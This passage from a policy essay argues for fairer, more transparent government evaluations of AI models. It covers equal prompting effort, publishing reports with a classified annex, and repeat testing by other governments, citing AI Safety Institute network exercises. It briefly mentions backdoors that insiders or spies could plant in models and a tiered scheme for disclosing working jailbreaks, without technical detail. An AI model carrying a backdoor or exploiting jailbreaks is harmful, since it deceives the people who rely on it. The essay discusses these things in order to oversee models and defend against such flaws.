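Identical conditions aren't always fair, though, because a model's score can depend on the prompts. In Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same Meta model the same reading test. The model scored 82.7 with prompts the Americans had spent extra time improving, and 73.3 with basic instructions from the British. An American tester who had spent months learning how to prompt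 American models could easily produce a gap of that size between equally good American and Chinese models.

For that reason the network's guide separates grading from prompting. Evaluators should grade every model by the same rules, but they may need different prompts to get the best from each. The fair standard for prompting is therefore equal effort. An evaluator could allow the same staff hours and computing budget for tuning each model, then publish both figures. Models the evaluator knows well would still have an advantage, so it could also invite every developer, domestic or foreign, to suggest settings.

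The rule should also cover which models are tested. An agency that looks for backdoors in Chinese models should also look for them in American ones, because a disgruntled employee or a foreign spy could plant one in either. American companies may object, and under a voluntary system they could refuse. If one refuses, the agency should say so in its report, or readers may assume that it searched the model and found no backdoors.

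### Publishing by default, with a classified annex

Under this rule, an evaluator publishes a report on every completed test by a deadline and moves only dangerous details to a secret annex. Officials then need a reason to withhold a report, whereas those at the US centre can currently choose not to publish.

Some test material is dangerous, because a good question about nerve agents, with its correct answer, is part of a recipe for making them. But secrecy also protects weak tests and political favours. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the White House's secret evaluations leave people free to suspect cronyism whether it approves a model or restricts one. It accepts that some details should stay classified, but thinks officials can protect these with narrower secrecy. The secrecy of the current classified benchmark for cyber skills goes well beyond that, since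 it covers even the threshold.

Several groups have proposed ways to sort the material. The Canadian post distinguishes three audiences, which are the public, trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes, and the developer. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* has three similar tiers for biological tests. A government could combine these proposals as follows.

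| Material | Public | Trusted bodies | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, method, model version, and scores with ranges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons questions and answers | A description and harmless examples | Yes, after vetting | No |
| Jailbreaks that work | That they exist and how serious they are | Yes | Yes, in full |
| Questions kept for future tests | No | Only the second holder | No |

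The entry on jailbreaks is likely to be the most disputed. The Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, would normally disclose specific weaknesses in a model only privately. Secrecy is sensible until the company has fixed the problem, but afterwards it mostly protects the company from embarrassment. The evaluator should therefore publish a summary once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed.

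Experts can also do some of the work without using secret material. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit, describes a working group on biological evaluations that uses only public information and general discussion, and forbids participants to disclose confidential material. Such a group can agree on what a good biological test should cover, but it can't check whether an agency's secret questions meet that standard. The group NTI describes also doesn't plan to test or certify models.

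Officials could still abuse the annex by labeling awkward findings as dangerous. To help prevent this, the evaluator could be required to state in the public report how many findings it had moved to the annex and under which heading, such as "weapons information" or "unfixed flaw". People outside the administration, such as the senior members of both parties on a congressional committee, could also be required to read the annex and say publicly if too much was kept secret.

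### Repetition by another government

If two governments run the same test and get similar results, a politician in one country would struggle to dismiss the results as the invention of a rival party at home. Rigging the results would also take cooperation between two administrations, which often belong to different political traditions.

The network that wrote the guide is the obvious body to organise this. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It was renamed in December 2025. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that the change reflected a "re-focus" on testing and evaluation methods. Britain became the coordinator, and the British technology department,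 DSIT (2025), said the network's mission was to make trust the foundation of progress.

The joint exercises show how hard it is to repeat a test exactly. In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes also gave Meta's model a set of school mathematics problems, a simple test with one right answer per question. The model scored 96.4% in the American run, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The three teams then shared their code and logs, and traced the differences to how their software read the answers and how long it let the model write. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the correction. Without the shared logs, a suspicious reader might have blamed the differences on national bias. Singapore AISI reports that the episode led the members to discuss preregistration.

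The second exercise, in early 2025, looked at testing in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and it also compared AI graders with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The third, later that year, tested agents. Nine members took part. The United States did not, although the cyber tests used software from the US centre.

That third exercise also tested which settings affect results. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference to success on cyber tasks, but UK AISI later found that bigger budgets produced large gains with newer models. Because a setting that hardly affects one generation of models may strongly affect the next, the institutes can't agree on a standard set-up once and keep it.

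The Singaporean and Korean test from 2026 is the closest to a true repetition. Both institutes used the same tasks, models, scoring rules and grading model, but built their testing systems independently. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model completed 58.3% of runs without an error in Singapore's system and 35.0% in Korea's. With 60 runs in each system, that gap is probably too large to be chance. On this measure, the model ranked first of three in Singapore's system and last in Korea's. But on the same tasks it was the safest model in both systems, with 100% of its runs fully safe in Singapore's and 98.3% in Korea's.

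So repeating a test confirms large differences between models much better than it confirms exact scores. Two governments should expect to agree that one model protects data far better than another, but their exact success rates may differ by ten or twenty points. If an official lowered a score by five points, the change could pass for an ordinary difference between laboratories, but a repeat test would probably reveal that an official had reported a dangerous model as harmless. Sharing logs, as in the pilot, would make smaller changes visible too.

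In many joint evaluations, the partners don't repeat each other's tests. When the American and British institutes examined OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to NIST. Running different tests covers more risks in the limited time before a release, but it means neither institute can confirm the other's results. As a compromise, the institutes could repeat a small, randomly chosen share of each other's tests.

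Sharing test material has its own risks. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. Sharing weapons tests between two close allies is therefore more realistic than sharing them among all ten members.

The network's members are also mostly friendly democracies, and China is not a member. When NIST describes the network, it mentions an aim to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A Chinese reader has little reason to see agreement within this group as neutral between countries. The agreement is better evidence of neutrality between American parties, since a British or Japanese tester gains nothing from helping Republicans or Democrats.

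The remaining obstacle is access to the models. Anyone can repeat a test on a model with public weights, including many of the leading Chinese models. The best American models are private, so another government can test them only if the company agrees and Washington doesn't object. UK AISI's 17-day wait for new models in September 2026 shows how easily this access can fail. Other governments are therefore least able to repeat tests on the models whose results an American administration has most reason to soften. A written agreement giving each institute access on the same day would fix this, provided it also bound the next administration.
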